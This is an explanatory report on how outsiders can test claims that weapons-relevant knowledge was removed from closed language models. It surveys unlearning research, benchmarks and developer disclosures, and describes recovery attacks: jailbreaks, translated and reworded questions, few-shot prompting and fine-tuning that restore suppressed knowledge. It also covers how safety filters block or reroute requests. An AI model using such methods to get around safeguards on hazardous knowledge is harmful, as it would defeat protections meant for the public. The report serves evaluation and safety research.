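# Testing claims that hazardous knowledge was removed from closed AI models

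## What does it mean to remove knowledge from a language model?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or fragment of a word (a *token*). It learns to do this from a very large body of text, and in the process it picks up facts such as capitals, recipes and the melting points of chemicals. Removing knowledge from a model means making it lose some of those facts or preventing it from learning them in the first place. Some developers say they have fully or partly done this with knowledge that could help someone build a weapon. Many of their models are closed, meaning that outsiders can use them only through servers run by the developer or a partner. An outsider can test the claim by questioning the model and, where the host allows it, training it a little further. How much either test can show depends on what "removed" means, and people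 use the word in several different ways.

### Where a model keeps what it knows

A language model stores what it has learned in its *weights*, which are numbers set during training. A large model has billions of them. During training, the model predicts the next token in a text, and the training program compares the prediction with the actual token and adjusts the weights slightly to make that token more likely. The weights don't change after training. When a user types a question, the model combines it with the weights in a long series of calculations. The intermediate results are called *activations*, and they differ from one input to the next.

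*LLM Unlearning for Cyber Defense* (Shankar, Bhardwaj and colleagues, 2026) explains that a language model spreads each fact over many weights that also hold other facts, so an attempt to change one fact can damage another. *Machine Unlearning Doesn't Do What You Think* (Bogen, Cooper and colleagues, 2024) argues that a model, unlike a database, has no entry that someone can find and delete.

Suppose a few hundred web pages describe brelzine, an invented chemical, as a harmless yellow dye that melts at 84 °C. Someone asks a closed model for brelzine's melting point and gets no useful answer.

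The question was sent through a *sampling API*, a service that takes a prompt and returns the model's answer, sometimes with the probability the model assigned to each token. Some hosts also sell *hosted fine-tuning*. The customer uploads examples, typically questions with the desired answers. The host trains the model further on them and serves the altered copy without giving the customer the weights.

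### Four causes of the same silence

*Data filtering* takes chosen material out of the training text before training starts, so the model might never be trained on the brelzine pages. *Deep Ignorance* (O'Brien, Casper and colleagues, 2025) describes a filter for biology text related to weapons. It flags documents that contain terms from a list. The stricter version removed every flagged document, which was 8.42% of the documents in the main training stage. In the gentler version, a small classifier checks the flagged documents and restores those it classifies as harmless. O'Brien and colleagues then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the remaining text. Filtering counts as removal only for the information the filter caught, because that information never entered the weights. The filtered models still answered well when the prompt contained a passage with the answer, so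 a model that had never been trained on text about brelzine could still give 84 °C if the prompt included the data sheet.

Alternatively, the model may have learned about brelzine, and the developer then tried to remove that knowledge. *Unlearning* means changing a trained model with the aim of making it lose chosen knowledge. The oldest method for language models, gradient ascent, runs training backwards on the unwanted text, changing the weights so that the correct tokens become less likely. Developers usually combine this with ordinary training on other text to protect the model's other abilities. Other methods target the model's activations. In *The WMDP Benchmark*, Li, Pan and colleagues (2024) trained a model so that its activations shift in a chosen direction on hazardous text but stay close to their original values on harmless text.

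Whether unlearning removes knowledge is an open question for each method and model. In *SoK*, Ren, Xing and colleagues (2025) sort unlearning methods by whether their inventors intended to remove knowledge or only suppress it. They report that the methods intended to remove knowledge mostly seem to suppress it; no theory guarantees that gradient ascent erases anything. In *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, Deeb and Roger (2024) retrained unlearned models on some of the lost facts and recovered 88% of the original accuracy on other lost facts that nobody could guess from the first ones. Most of the information had evidently remained in those models.

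A developer can also leave the knowledge in place and train the model to decline to answer. When asked about brelzine, the model responds with a refusal or "I don't know". This is suppression, in which the information is still in the weights but the model does not normally express it.

Finally, the cause may be an *outer filter*, a safeguard separate from the model that blocks or reroutes a request before the model receives it, or an answer before the user does. The filter leaves the weights unchanged, so this too is suppression, applied to the whole product's output. Bogen and colleagues point out that a filter has to be able to recognise a topic to block it, so even if the model holds no knowledge of brelzine, the system around it probably does.

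The wording of a reply does not reliably show why the model gave it. A model that never read about brelzine may say it does not know, or may confidently state a wrong temperature, and a developer can train a model that knows the right one to do either. Products also combine these measures. For that reason, Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026), in *Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations*, warn that tests on the commercial version of a model can miss what the underlying model can do.

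### The model that never saw the data

Nobody can look up brelzine in the weights, so researchers judge unlearning by comparing two models. The *forget set* is the texts or facts that the model should lose, here the few hundred web pages. The *reference model* is trained in the same way on everything except the forget set. Unlearning has succeeded when the changed model at least "behaves like" the reference model (Liu, 2024, *Machine Unlearning in 2024*).

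Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, give the formal version. Let D be the training data and F the forget set, so that the reference model comes from training on D∖F, all of D except F. Training involves chance, and two runs on the same text yield slightly different models, so the comparison is between distributions of models. Exact unlearning requires the two distributions to be identical. Approximate unlearning requires only that some chosen distance between them stay below a tolerance:

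Dist( Unlearn(Train(D), F), Train(D∖F) ) ≤ τ

The distance may concern the weights or the behaviour. One common choice, borrowed from privacy research, says that for any outcome S,

Pr[unlearned model gives S] ≤ e^ε · Pr[reference model gives S] + δ

and the same with the two models swapped. Suppose a tester offers four melting points for brelzine and reference models, guessing blindly, pick 84 °C a quarter of the time. With ε = 0.1 and δ = 0, a properly unlearned model must pick it between 22.6% and 27.6% of the time. The lower limit matters as much as the upper one. A model that *never* picks 84 °C fails, because it could hardly avoid the right answer so reliably without some trace of which answer is right.

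This standard is useful because the reference model defines how ignorant a model should be after the knowledge is removed. Checking only that the model does not answer is too weak a test, since a refusal would pass. It is also hard to define what knowing nothing about brelzine would mean, because a model trained on text about similar dyes may make a decent guess.

It also exposes cases where knowledge only appears to have been removed. Ren and colleagues describe an experiment on three kinds of synthetic questions: some the model had learned and then unlearned, some it had learned and kept, and some it had never met. After unlearning, the activations for the kept and never-met questions were still close together, but those for the unlearned questions had moved far away. The model was reacting to the unlearned questions as a distinct class instead of treating them as unfamiliar, and this reaction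 produced its apparent ignorance. *Deep Ignorance* reports a similar result. When O'Brien and colleagues added circuit breaking, which scrambles a model's activations on hazardous text, the models did badly on biology questions even with the answer in the prompt. That may be useful as a safeguard, but a model that had never read about brelzine would still be able to use the data sheet if given it.

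One objection to this standard is that retraining a large model without the forget set is often too expensive. Yoon and colleagues reply that the cost doesn't change the definition, and that researchers can use a smaller retrained model, or a copy saved before training on the forget set, as the reference if they disclose the substitution. Another objection is that it isn't always clear what the reference model would do. Liu asks, for example, what a model should take Joe Biden to be, if not a politician.

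For hazardous knowledge, the most serious objection is that the forget set may not cover everything the knowledge came from. Jha, Allouah and colleagues (2026) note in *What to Forget in Unlearning?* that someone who wants a model to stop reproducing a song rarely knows which documents, quotations and near-copies in the training data support it. Knowledge of how to do something dangerous is harder to trace because, unlike a song, it has no fixed text and may come from thousands of documents that are each harmless alone. Xu, Du and colleagues (2026) observe in *Machine Unlearning for Large Language Models* that a convenient forget set can leave out records that contributed. If a textbook on dyes that stays in the training data lets a reader work out that brelzine melts at about 84 °C, a model retrained without the brelzine pages will work it out too. The retraining succeeds completely as data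 deletion but fails anyone who wanted the model not to know the melting point.

Yoon and colleagues conclude that researchers should use "unlearning" only for deleting a specified dataset and call other methods what they are, such as suppression or editing. They have a point, though much of the field still uses the word more broadly. For a claim about hazardous knowledge, the reference model is most useful as an example of a model that truly lacks the knowledge.

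### Three levels of forgetting

Bogen and colleagues and Ren and colleagues both work with two categories, removal and suppression. Shankar and colleagues put a level in between:

- *Behavioural suppression.* Under ordinary questioning the model does not give the melting point. The information may be wholly intact.
- *Weakened internal representation* (they write "representation-level attenuation"). The trace of brelzine inside the model is fainter, and someone who works at it may recover part of it.
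- *True forgetting.* The model matches the reference model, in its answers and in its internals.

Refusal training and outer filters aim only for behavioural suppression. A model trained on perfectly filtered data achieves true forgetting by definition, because it is the reference model. Unlearning could achieve anything from behavioural suppression to true forgetting, but Shankar and colleagues find that none of the method families they review achieves true forgetting. They cite work by Łucki and colleagues, who altered an unlearned model's activations while it ran, without changing its weights. Its score on a test of hazardous biology rose to 64.7%, compared with 64.4% before unlearning.

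Surveys disagree about whether a model must forget hazardous knowledge or only stop revealing it. Shankar and colleagues hold that only true forgetting is a meaningful defence, since a determined attacker may get access to the weights. Ren and colleagues think suppression can be enough for filtering harmful knowledge. For the everyday safety of a closed model whose weights stay secure, Ren and colleagues have the stronger argument. But a developer who says the knowledge is gone is claiming more than that the model won't reveal it. If the knowledge were only suppressed, that claim would be false even if no user ever extracted it.

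### What each kind of access opens

How thoroughly a tester can examine a model depends on the access the developer grants. Charnock and colleagues sort this access into black-box (questions and answers only), grey-box (some view of the internals, or the ability to fine-tune) and white-box (full access to the internals). According to *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), most third-party evaluations are done with black-box access.

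| Access | What the tester sees | What the tester can change | Category in Charnock and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sampling | Answers, sometimes token probabilities | The prompt | Black-box; grey-box with token probabilities |
| Hosted fine-tuning | Answers of the retrained copy | The weights, but only indirectly, through training examples | Grey-box, if the host does not screen the examples |
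| Activations | The intermediate numbers for each input | Nothing if the access is read-only; otherwise the activations themselves | Grey-box to view, white-box to change |
| Weights | Every stored number, and all of the above | Anything, including the training objective | White-box |

A tester who can only sample from the model is limited to asking about brelzine in different ways. Fine-tuning changes the model's weights, so it may recover knowledge that no question would bring out.

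### WMDP, the usual test

One question about one dye is weak evidence of what a model knows, so researchers use sets of questions. For hazardous knowledge, they usually use WMDP, the Weapons of Mass Destruction Proxy. Li and colleagues built it with specialists in biosecurity, cybersecurity and chemistry, at a cost of over $200,000. The conference version of *The WMDP Benchmark* has 3,668 multiple-choice questions with four options each, so random guessing scores about 25%. The questions are a proxy because a public list of truly dangerous facts would itself be a hazard. They instead cover knowledge that leads up to such facts, is closely related to them or forms part of them.

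Li and colleagues note that a high score does not make a model dangerous, because the model may be unable to combine what it knows into a working plan. A high score may not even show knowledge, since O'Brien and colleagues found that always choosing the longest option scores 46% on the biology part. They therefore made a stricter set of 868 questions by removing those that three other models could answer from the options alone, and a second set of 1,076 in which the model rates each answer separately, so it cannot compare them.

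Li and colleagues reason that a model with a poor score on WMDP probably lacks the knowledge that misuse would require. This is reasonable if nobody has tried to lower the model's score. Once a developer has trained a model to do badly on such questions, a score near 25% is equally consistent with a model that has lost the knowledge and one that still has it but doesn't reveal it. Yoon and colleagues therefore class WMDP as a measure of suppressed capability.

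## What have developers of closed models said they removed or left out?

Developers mostly make claims about removal in *system cards* or *model cards*, the reports that accompany a new model and describe its training and safety tests. Each claim is usually a sentence or two long. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google have each written about filtering training data, and Anthropic has also written about reducing a skill during training and about leaving some training out. No company says in these statements that a model's weights hold no hazardous knowledge. Developers have denied most directly that their models hold copyrighted text, telling courts that the models do not store the books they trained on.

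### Filtering the training text

OpenAI released GPT-4o, a closed model, in 2024. The company writes in its *GPT-4o System Card* that it screened the training data with its Moderation API (an automated service that flags harmful text) and other classifiers. The aim was to remove text that might lead to harmful output or spread dangerous information, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear (CBRN) material was one of the targets. OpenAI adds that filtering alone cannot deal with harms that depend on context, and that most of its effective safeguards come after *pretraining*, the first stage in which a model learns from large amounts of text.

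OpenAI is claiming here that it ran a filter whose targets included CBRN content. That claim would be true even if the filter missed most of the relevant documents.

In August 2025 OpenAI released gpt-oss, a pair of models whose weights anyone can download. OpenAI wrote in the model card that it had filtered the training data, "especially around hazardous biosecurity knowledge", by reusing the CBRN filters from GPT-4o. *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks* (2025), an OpenAI paper on how much harm an attacker could do by fine-tuning gpt-oss, also describes this filtering and adds that OpenAI downsampled several biology-related datasets by a factor of about two.

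Downsampling is unlikely to remove a fact that appears in many documents. Suppose OpenAI dropped half the documents at random. A fact that appears in *n* documents would then disappear with probability 1/2ⁿ, which is 50% for a fact in one document and about 0.1% for a fact in ten. About half of the few hundred pages about brelzine would remain, and the model could still learn the melting point from them. OpenAI may instead have kept every document and shown each one to the model less often, in which case no fact would disappear. O'Brien and colleagues reported what share of documents their filter removed, but OpenAI gave no such figure for gpt-oss.

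Because OpenAI reused the filter, the open model, gpt-oss, offers some evidence about the closed one, GPT-4o. If gpt-oss can state specialised facts that the filter was meant to catch, and could not have inferred them from other text, then the filter probably let them into GPT-4o's training data as well. If it can't, that is much weaker evidence that the filter kept them out, because gpt-oss was trained only on text, with some of the biology reduced, and may lack the facts for reasons other than the filter.

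Other developers' statements about filtering are vaguer. Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* describes "safety filtering" of the training data and gives pornographic material, violent material and child sexual abuse material as examples, but not weapons knowledge. In its October 2026 summaries of Claude Opus 5.5, Sonnet 5.5 and Haiku 5.5, Anthropic (2026) mentions only "data cleaning and filtering methods, including deduplication and classification". Deduplication means deleting repeated copies, while classification could mean sorting text by hazard, language or quality. Anthropic experimented in 2025 with filtering weapons-related text out of pretraining data, but this wording does not show whether it applied such a filter to a model it sells.

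### Claude Opus 4.7 and the attempt to reduce a skill

Anthropic made a more unusual claim about Claude Opus 4.7, which it released to everyone in April 2026. A week earlier, it had restricted a stronger model, Claude Mythos Preview, to selected partners because of that model's ability to find and exploit software flaws. Mythos Preview was Anthropic's strongest model at the time. In the Opus 4.7 announcement, Anthropic said the new model's cyber capabilities were less advanced than Mythos Preview's, and added in brackets that "during its training we experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities".

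"Differentially" means that cyber skill should fall by more than other skills do. Write C for a model's cyber score and G for its score on everything else. The attempt succeeded if

C(without the efforts) − C(with them) > G(without the efforts) − G(with them)

Outsiders can measure only the two terms for the model Anthropic released. The other two are for a version of Opus 4.7 trained without the efforts, which serves the same purpose here as the reference model in unlearning. Anthropic did not describe the method or give the size of any reduction in the announcement, and "experimented with efforts" would be true even if the experiment failed.

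In *‘We experimented with efforts to differentially reduce these capabilities’*, an article for the trade site ITPro, Bathgate distinguishes the training effort from the model's refusals and filters, and cannot recall another developer trying to weaken a frontier model in this way. But the headline states that Anthropic "toned down" the model, which presents an attempt as a result.

The published scores are loosely consistent with a successful reduction. Anthropic reported that Opus 4.7 was notably better at software engineering than the previous model, Opus 4.6, but the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reviewed the system card in *Opus 4.7 Part 1* and found the cyber results roughly level. On CyberGym, which tests whether a model can reproduce known flaws in real software, Opus 4.7 scored 73% and Opus 4.6 scored 74%. Both scored 96% on another test, Cybench, which is too close to the maximum to tell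 them apart. In a test on the Firefox browser, Opus 4.7 produced a full *exploit* (code that turns a flaw into control of a program) in three of 250 trials (1.2%), and Opus 4.6 did so in two of 250 (0.8%). However, the rate of partial successes on that test rose from 22.8% for Opus 4.6 to 45.2% for Opus 4.7.

The model could have improved at coding while its cyber scores stayed flat because Anthropic held cyber skill back, or because the coding gains were in work that has little to do with security. The rise in partial successes suggests that anything Anthropic did to limit cyber skill did not stop the model from improving at the earlier steps.

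### Claude Opus 5 and the training that Anthropic left out

Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 on 24 July 2026. In the model's *System Card* (2026), the company writes, "We did not deliberately train Claude Opus 5 on cybersecurity tasks", and adds that any cyber skill "likely" comes from general improvement.

This claim is about security exercises and leaves open what the model has read. A model can learn a great deal about software flaws from public code, bug reports and textbooks without such exercises. The card describes the training data in the same general wording about cleaning and filtering as Anthropic's later summaries, so it gives no reason to think that security text was missing. Anthropic also does not present Opus 5 as harmless in this area, and it gave the model cyber safeguards much like those on its most capable public model.

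Anthropic compared Opus 5 with its predecessor, Opus 4.8, and with Mythos 5, the stronger successor to Mythos Preview. It ran the tests with its outer filters off. In the Firefox 147 test, the model receives crashes that an earlier Claude model found in that version of the browser. It tries to turn one into a working exploit against the browser's JavaScript engine, with some of the browser's usual defences absent. The test covers 50 categories of crash, with five trials on each. In OSS-Fuzz, the model looks for flaws in open-source programs without hints. ExploitBench covers Chrome's JavaScript engine, and CyScenarioBench covers multi-stage attacks on simulated networks.

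| Anthropic's test | Opus 4.8 | Opus 5 | Mythos 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Firefox 147: full exploits | 8.8% | 52.4% | 88.4% |
| Firefox 147: at least partial success | 68.8% | 87.2% | 90.0% |
| OSS-Fuzz: programs with any success | 38.5% | 79.4% | 80% |
| OSS-Fuzz: complete exploits | 0 | 4 | 13 |
| ExploitBench: complete exploits | 2 | 99 | 132 |
| CyScenarioBench: challenges solved | 24.4% | 33.7% | 47.0% |

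Opus 5 nearly matches Mythos 5 at finding flaws but falls behind at exploiting them. The Firefox results suggest that this is because the last step is hard and weaker models fail at it more often, rather than because exploit-writing was removed from Opus 5. Of the trials in which a model got at least partway, Opus 4.8 finished 13%, Opus 5 finished 60% and Mythos 5 finished 98%.

The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests models before release, got a different ranking. It tested early versions of Opus 5, provided by Anthropic, on three *cyber ranges*, simulated networks in which the model starts from a foothold and must reach a set goal. The institute concluded that Opus 5 performed similarly to Mythos 5 and Mythos Preview. On a simulated company network, Opus 5 reached the goal in 8 of 10 attempts. On a better-defended network that no model has completed, its best attempt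 reached step 22 of 23, one step further than either Mythos model, although it completed fewer steps on average. Opus 5 and Mythos 5 both failed on the third range, an industrial control system, where Mythos Preview succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts.

These results don't contradict Anthropic's. The Firefox test requires a model to develop a new exploit from a crash. The ranges contain old software, configuration errors and reused passwords, so a model can get far by planning patiently and combining known weaknesses. The institute also tested versions earlier than the one Anthropic released, and ten attempts are too few to distinguish models with fairly similar success rates. With 8 successes in 10, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 44% to 97%.

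Both sets of tests help measure how good Opus 5 is at hacking, which depends on the task, but neither is much evidence of whether Anthropic deliberately trained it to hack. A model that never practised writing exploits could score 52.4% on Firefox if it became much better at programming, and so could a model that practised a lot and then had its ability partly reduced. The sixfold rise from Opus 4.8 might make a reader suspicious of the claim, and an outsider could check whether cyber scores rose faster than programming scores in general. But even a clear excess could have an innocent explanation, such as ordinary debugging exercises that happened to teach habits useful for hacking. Anthropic's training records would be far better evidence than any score.

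### When another model answers

Anthropic measured these models with its filters off, which outside customers usually cannot do. With some of its products, a customer may get an answer from a different model than the one they chose.

In June 2026 Anthropic released Claude Fable 5, which has the same weights as Mythos 5 but adds filters outside the model that detect requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, among other topics. In Anthropic's apps, a flagged request went to Opus 4.8, and the app told the user. The API blocked flagged requests by default and returned a reason, but customers could opt in to having another model answer.

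This is suppression by the product. CyberScoop's *Anthropic’s new model is Mythos on a leash* correctly describes it as the same underlying model, with answers on some topics drawn from an older one. The headline of Claims Journal's *Anthropic Releases Mythos-Like Model Without Cyber Capabilities* (2026) suggests removal, but the article describes blocking and rerouting.

A tester can make the same mistake with numbers. If the filters reroute a share *r* of the questions, then

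measured score = *r* × (fallback model's score) + (1 − *r*) × (tested model's score)

Suppose a tester puts 100 biology questions to Fable 5 in the app. The filters send 80 to Opus 4.8, which answers 40 correctly, and Fable 5 answers 18 of the other 20 correctly. The tester records a score of 58%, but 40 of the 58 correct answers came from Opus 4.8. Dropping the rerouted questions gives Fable 5 a score of 90%, but only on questions the filters classified as harmless. The tester still doesn't know how Fable 5 would have done on the other 80.

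Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology requests blocked, according to its *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026). On 7 August it announced narrower filters that cut biology fallbacks by about 85% but still covered virology, toxicology and molecular design. By then the fallback model was Opus 5. A tester who ran the same biology questions in the app in June and again in August could therefore have seen the score jump even though Fable 5's weights had not changed. Anthropic also says that Fable 5 can outperform experts on some complex biological tasks, so a poor score from the product would not be evidence that the model lacks biological knowledge.

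When filters block a request without rerouting it, the product can look almost incapable. Anthropic reported in May 2026 that Opus 4.8 solved 78.8% of CyberGym without its safeguards and 1.0% with them, while Opus 4.7 solved 73.1% and 7.1%. A customer testing the two products would therefore have found Opus 4.8 weaker, even though it is the more capable model. On the Firefox test, neither model scored at all with the safeguards on.

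Filters can also produce a pattern that looks like selective unlearning. Opus 5's safeguards allow customers to look for flaws in source code but block the same work on compiled programs, because attackers more often need the latter. Someone who tested both would see an odd gap in a capable model's skills that was actually the result of company policy.

Security professionals can apply to Anthropic for an exemption from some of the cyber filters. Testers can also avoid some cases of mistaking a safeguard for a weak model by recording which model answered each question and counting blocked requests separately from wrong answers, but this requires the developer to disclose when a safeguard acts. Mowshowitz, in *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, recounts that one of Fable 5's safeguards, aimed at people building rival AI models, at first limited the model's usefulness for that work without telling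 the user. Anthropic then changed it to a visible fallback. While the safeguard was hidden, a tester in that field could not have known whether the model was weak or the safeguard was limiting it.

Anthropic has since added such filters to more of its models. It described Opus 5.5 as the first Opus model to launch with both cybersecurity and biology safeguards similar to those on Fable 5.1. The underlying models have kept improving, and Anthropic reported that Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 had the strongest cyber capabilities of any models it had released.

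### Turning the claims into something a test could refute

A test can refute a claim only if the claim rules out some result that a tester could observe. "We filtered the data" doesn't rule out any such result. A tester could check the claim "The model picks 84 °C for brelzine no more often than a model that never saw the pages" by asking both models and counting how often each picks 84 °C.

Most of the developers' claims need to be made more precise in this way, and the precise version is often stronger than what the developer said. If GPT-4o turned out to have learned a specialised fact that its filter targeted, that would show that the filter missed something, but OpenAI's statement that it used a filter would still be true.

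| Claim | Statement a test could refute | Can outsiders test it? |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI filtered CBRN material out of GPT-4o's training data | GPT-4o does no better on specialised CBRN questions than a similar model that never saw such material | Only in this stronger form, and only with a suitable comparison model |
| OpenAI reused that filter for gpt-oss | gpt-oss holds no specialised facts of the kind the filter targets | Yes, in this stronger form; the weights are public |
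| OpenAI halved several biology datasets for gpt-oss | None: the claim names no dataset and rules out no answer | Too vague |
| Anthropic "experimented with efforts" to reduce Opus 4.7's cyber skill | Opus 4.7 is worse at cyber tasks than other Claude models that program equally well | Too vague as written; the stronger form is testable but would not show the cause |
| Anthropic did not deliberately train Opus 5 on cyber tasks | None about the model's answers; training records could contradict it | No |
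| Anthropic gave Fable 5 the same weights as Mythos 5 | On requests that trigger no filter, Fable 5 does as well as Mythos 5 | Yes, with access to both |
| Fable 5 is "Without Cyber Capabilities" (headline in Claims Journal) | Fable 5's weights give it no cyber skill | Already refuted: Mythos 5, with the same weights, wrote full exploits in 88.4% of Firefox trials |
| Anthropic used "data cleaning and filtering methods" for its 5.5 models | None: the claim names no hazardous subject | Too vague |
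| Google applied "safety filtering" to Gemini 3 Pro's data | None about weapons knowledge, which the examples leave out | Too vague |

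## What can questioning a model through its API show?

Asking questions is the cheapest way to test a removal claim, and often the only way open to an outsider. If a developer says that a model no longer holds the facts about brelzine, and the model keeps answering 84 °C with no help from the prompt or a web search, the claim is false. A failure to answer is much weaker evidence that the knowledge is gone, so a good test gives the model many different chances to answer. Because the model could also guess correctly on any of them, the tester has to measure how often guessing alone would produce the right answer.

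### Building the test

The tester starts by choosing facts that were public before the model's training ended. Each fact should have a short answer that is plainly right or wrong and hard to guess. Brelzine's melting point is suitable, but its colour is too easy to guess, because anyone who knows that brelzine is a dye has a fair chance of saying yellow.

For comparison, the tester should also ask for the melting points of harmless dyes that are described on about as many web pages as brelzine. If the model doesn't give those correctly either, its failure to give brelzine's is not evidence that anyone removed the information. The tester should also ask about dyes whose names the tester has just made up. Their melting points can't have been in the training data, so the answers show how often the model gives 84 °C as a guess.

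Then the tester varies the question. *Generative Model Unlearning* (Feng, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes models that fail a direct question but produce the fact by another route. It recommends reversed questions and questions that need the fact as one step in an argument. For brelzine, the tester could ask which yellow dye melts at 84 °C, or whether a sample would melt in boiling water. The tester can also use multiple choice, open questions or sentences to finish. Translations are worth trying because an intervention made with English text may not carry over fully to other languages.

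Testers can also vary the prompt by adding worked examples. A *five-shot* prompt includes five solved questions before the real one, while a *zero-shot* prompt includes none. The examples show the model that it should answer and in what form. They should come from an unrelated subject so that they don't teach the model anything about dyes.

The tester then repeats each prompt. An API usually picks each token at random according to the model's probabilities, so the same prompt can produce different answers, and a fact that the model gives once in fifty tries will probably not appear in a single try. If the API returns token probabilities, the tester can sometimes read the chance of "84" from them instead of repeating the prompt.

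A tester who tries several wordings of a multiple-choice test and reports only the best score can mistake luck for knowledge. On 40 questions with four options each, a model that knows nothing gets 10 right on average and has a 2.6% chance of getting 16 or more. If the tester tries ten wordings and the results are independent, the chance that at least one reaches 16 is 1 − (1 − 0.026)¹⁰, or about 23%. The tester can avoid this problem by picking the best wording on half of the questions and reporting its score on the other half. Even then, 25% may be too low a bar on WMDP biology, because the longest option is often the right one and a model could pick it without knowing the answer.

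### A tenfold rise that starts below chance

In *Does Unlearning Truly Unlearn?*, Doshi and Stickland (2024) ran a test of this kind on two open models, Zephyr (7 billion weights) and Llama 3 (8 billion). They used two unlearning methods, LLMU and RMU. LLMU combines gradient ascent on the unwanted text with training that preserves the model's behavior on other text. RMU, from Li and colleagues, disturbs the model's activations on hazardous text. Doshi and Stickland then asked the unlearned models the questions again in plainer words, in other styles, in translation, and after five worked examples from subjects such as law and elementary mathematics.

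Some scores rose more than tenfold. The two largest rises came from Llama 3 after LLMU, when the researchers translated the questions. Its score went from 3.0% to 37.4% on WMDP biology and from 1.0% to 17.8% on WMDP cyber. Where worked examples helped more than any other change, the largest rise was about 3.5-fold, from 7.4% to 25.9% on a set of general biology questions.

A model that picks options at random scores 25%, so 3.0% and 1.0% are strangely low. Doshi and Stickland deliberately kept versions of the models that scored under 20%, and these versions scored that low mostly by not choosing an option, which counts as a wrong answer. The paper also gives each model's accuracy on the questions it answered. Dividing the overall score by that accuracy gives the share of questions the model answered, which can be used to calculate what it would have scored by guessing at the rest.

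| Llama 3 after LLMU | Biology, plain | Biology, translated | Cyber, plain | Cyber, translated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct, out of all questions | 3.0% | 37.4% | 1.0% | 17.8% |
| Correct, out of those it answered | 59.4% | 48.6% | 51.4% | 46.8% |
| Share it answered (calculated) | 5% | 77% | 2% | 38% |
| Score with guesses for the rest (calculated) | 27% | 43% | 26% | 33% |
| Score before unlearning | 71.0% | – | 46.6% | – |

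Translation made the model answer far more often, but slightly less accurately when it did. If unanswered questions are scored as random guesses, the twelvefold rise in biology shrinks to a rise from 27% to 43%, recovering a little over a third of the lost score. This is still good evidence that knowledge survived, because the model scored 37.4%, above chance, even with every unanswered question counted as wrong. The cyber evidence is weaker because the total score of 17.8% is below chance. It depends on the model's accuracy on the 38% of questions it answered, which may have been the easier ones.

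Doshi and Stickland also fine-tuned the unlearned models on ordinary web text unrelated to WMDP. After this fine-tuning, the Llama 3 model unlearned with LLMU scored 72.7% on biology and 47.1% on cyber, slightly above its scores before unlearning. It can hardly have learned that much specialised material from generic web text, so nearly all of the knowledge must have stayed in the weights, even though the most effective prompt had brought out only part of it.

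*Prompt Attacks Reveal Superficial Knowledge Removal in Unlearning Methods* (Jang, Hossain and colleagues, 2025) tested eight unlearning methods on three families of open models. It scored each answer in the wrong format as a guess, at 25%, instead of zero. Under this rule a model can't start from 1%, and most of the large rises in score disappear.

Two of the methods had about the same score for different reasons. After RMU, only 40% of the model's answers were in the right format, and about 40% of those were correct. Counting the other 60% of answers as 25% correct gives a score of 31% (0.4 × 40% + 0.6 × 25%). ELM, a method that makes words typical of an expert less likely, left 90% of the answers in the right format, but only about 30% were correct. A tester who sees only the total would think the two models had failed in the same way.

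Changes to the prompt barely affected the RMU model's accuracy. Only the ELM model's accuracy clearly rose, reaching 57.3% with one change that left the question itself intact, close to the original model's 66.5%. Jang and colleagues conclude that formatting explains many of the recoveries in earlier work better than retrieved knowledge does.

They are right about the size of those recoveries, but they go too far in describing RMU's removal as robust. RMU withstood the prompts, but it had not removed the knowledge. When Doshi and Stickland fine-tuned an RMU-treated Zephyr model on ordinary web text, its biology score returned to 65.7%, close to the original 66.3%.

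### Prompts written to get past refusals

A *jailbreak* is a prompt designed to get past a model's refusals. Most jailbreaks keep the question and change the text around it, so that the prompt no longer resembles those the model learned to refuse. People write some by hand, and a second model generates others by writing a prompt, reading the reply and trying again. If this kind of rewording produces a correct answer that nobody could have guessed, the model held the fact, because the rewording adds no knowledge. A wrong answer shows little, since models readily make things up.

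In *Can LLMs Truly Forget?*, Gupta, Surisetty and colleagues (2026), from the University of Massachusetts and Microsoft, tried jailbreaks on invented facts. They used TOFU, a public set of 200 fictional authors with 20 questions about each. They trained a 3-billion-weight version of Llama 3 on all 200 authors, then used four unlearning methods to remove two of them. On plain questions, three of the four models behaved almost exactly like a reference model that had never been trained on those two.

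A second model then wrote eight kinds of jailbreak for each of the 40 questions about these authors and reworked the ones that failed. A third model scored every reply from 0 to 1 by how much of the correct answer it contained, and any reply above 0.2 counted as a success. The success rate ranged from 72.8% to 84.3% depending on the unlearning method, compared with 87.5% for the model before unlearning.

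In December, eSecurity Planet's *Microsoft Study Finds AI Models Can Reveal Forgotten Facts* (2026) reported that researchers had recovered forgotten facts "in up to 84.3% of tests". The number is real, but it is the share of jailbreaks that met a lenient criterion for the worst-performing method, not the share of facts recovered.

The threshold also let through some false answers. One of the researchers read ten replies without seeing their scores and agreed with the automatic verdict on seven. In one disagreement, the question was what an author's parents did for a living. The model answered an architect and a journalist, but the correct answer is a florist and a game developer. The reply still passed with a score of 0.739, apparently because it was worded like the correct answer. A model with no training data about the author could have written it. Some of the questions are also easy to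 guess. The main example in the paper is the birthplace of an author named Al-Kuwaiti, and the answer is Kuwait City.

The study does not report the success rate of the same jailbreaks on the reference model. The best unlearning method lowered the rate from 87.5% to 72.8%. The published figures are consistent with a reference rate of 10%, which would mean the method closed only 19% of the gap between full knowledge and none, but also with a rate of 60%, which would mean it closed 53%.

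Even so, some of the knowledge clearly survived. One unlearned model named the French literary prize that the dataset assigns to the Kuwaiti novelist. Another repeated, word for word, a long sentence about a different author's parents. Neither answer could plausibly be a guess, and one clear case is enough to refute the claim that a model lost everything about an author. The study provides much weaker evidence about how much knowledge survived.

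Gupta and colleagues also translated the plain questions into seven languages, and only 33 of 1,116 replies (2.95%) counted as leaks. Their scoring method may explain why this seems to contradict Doshi and Stickland, who got their largest rises from translation. Gupta and colleagues measured how many words each reply shared with the reference answer. German had the highest leak rate, at 10%, while Arabic, Hindi and Japanese had none. If the reference answers stayed in English, a correct reply in Arabic script would share hardly any words with them and would be scored as if the model didn't know the answer.

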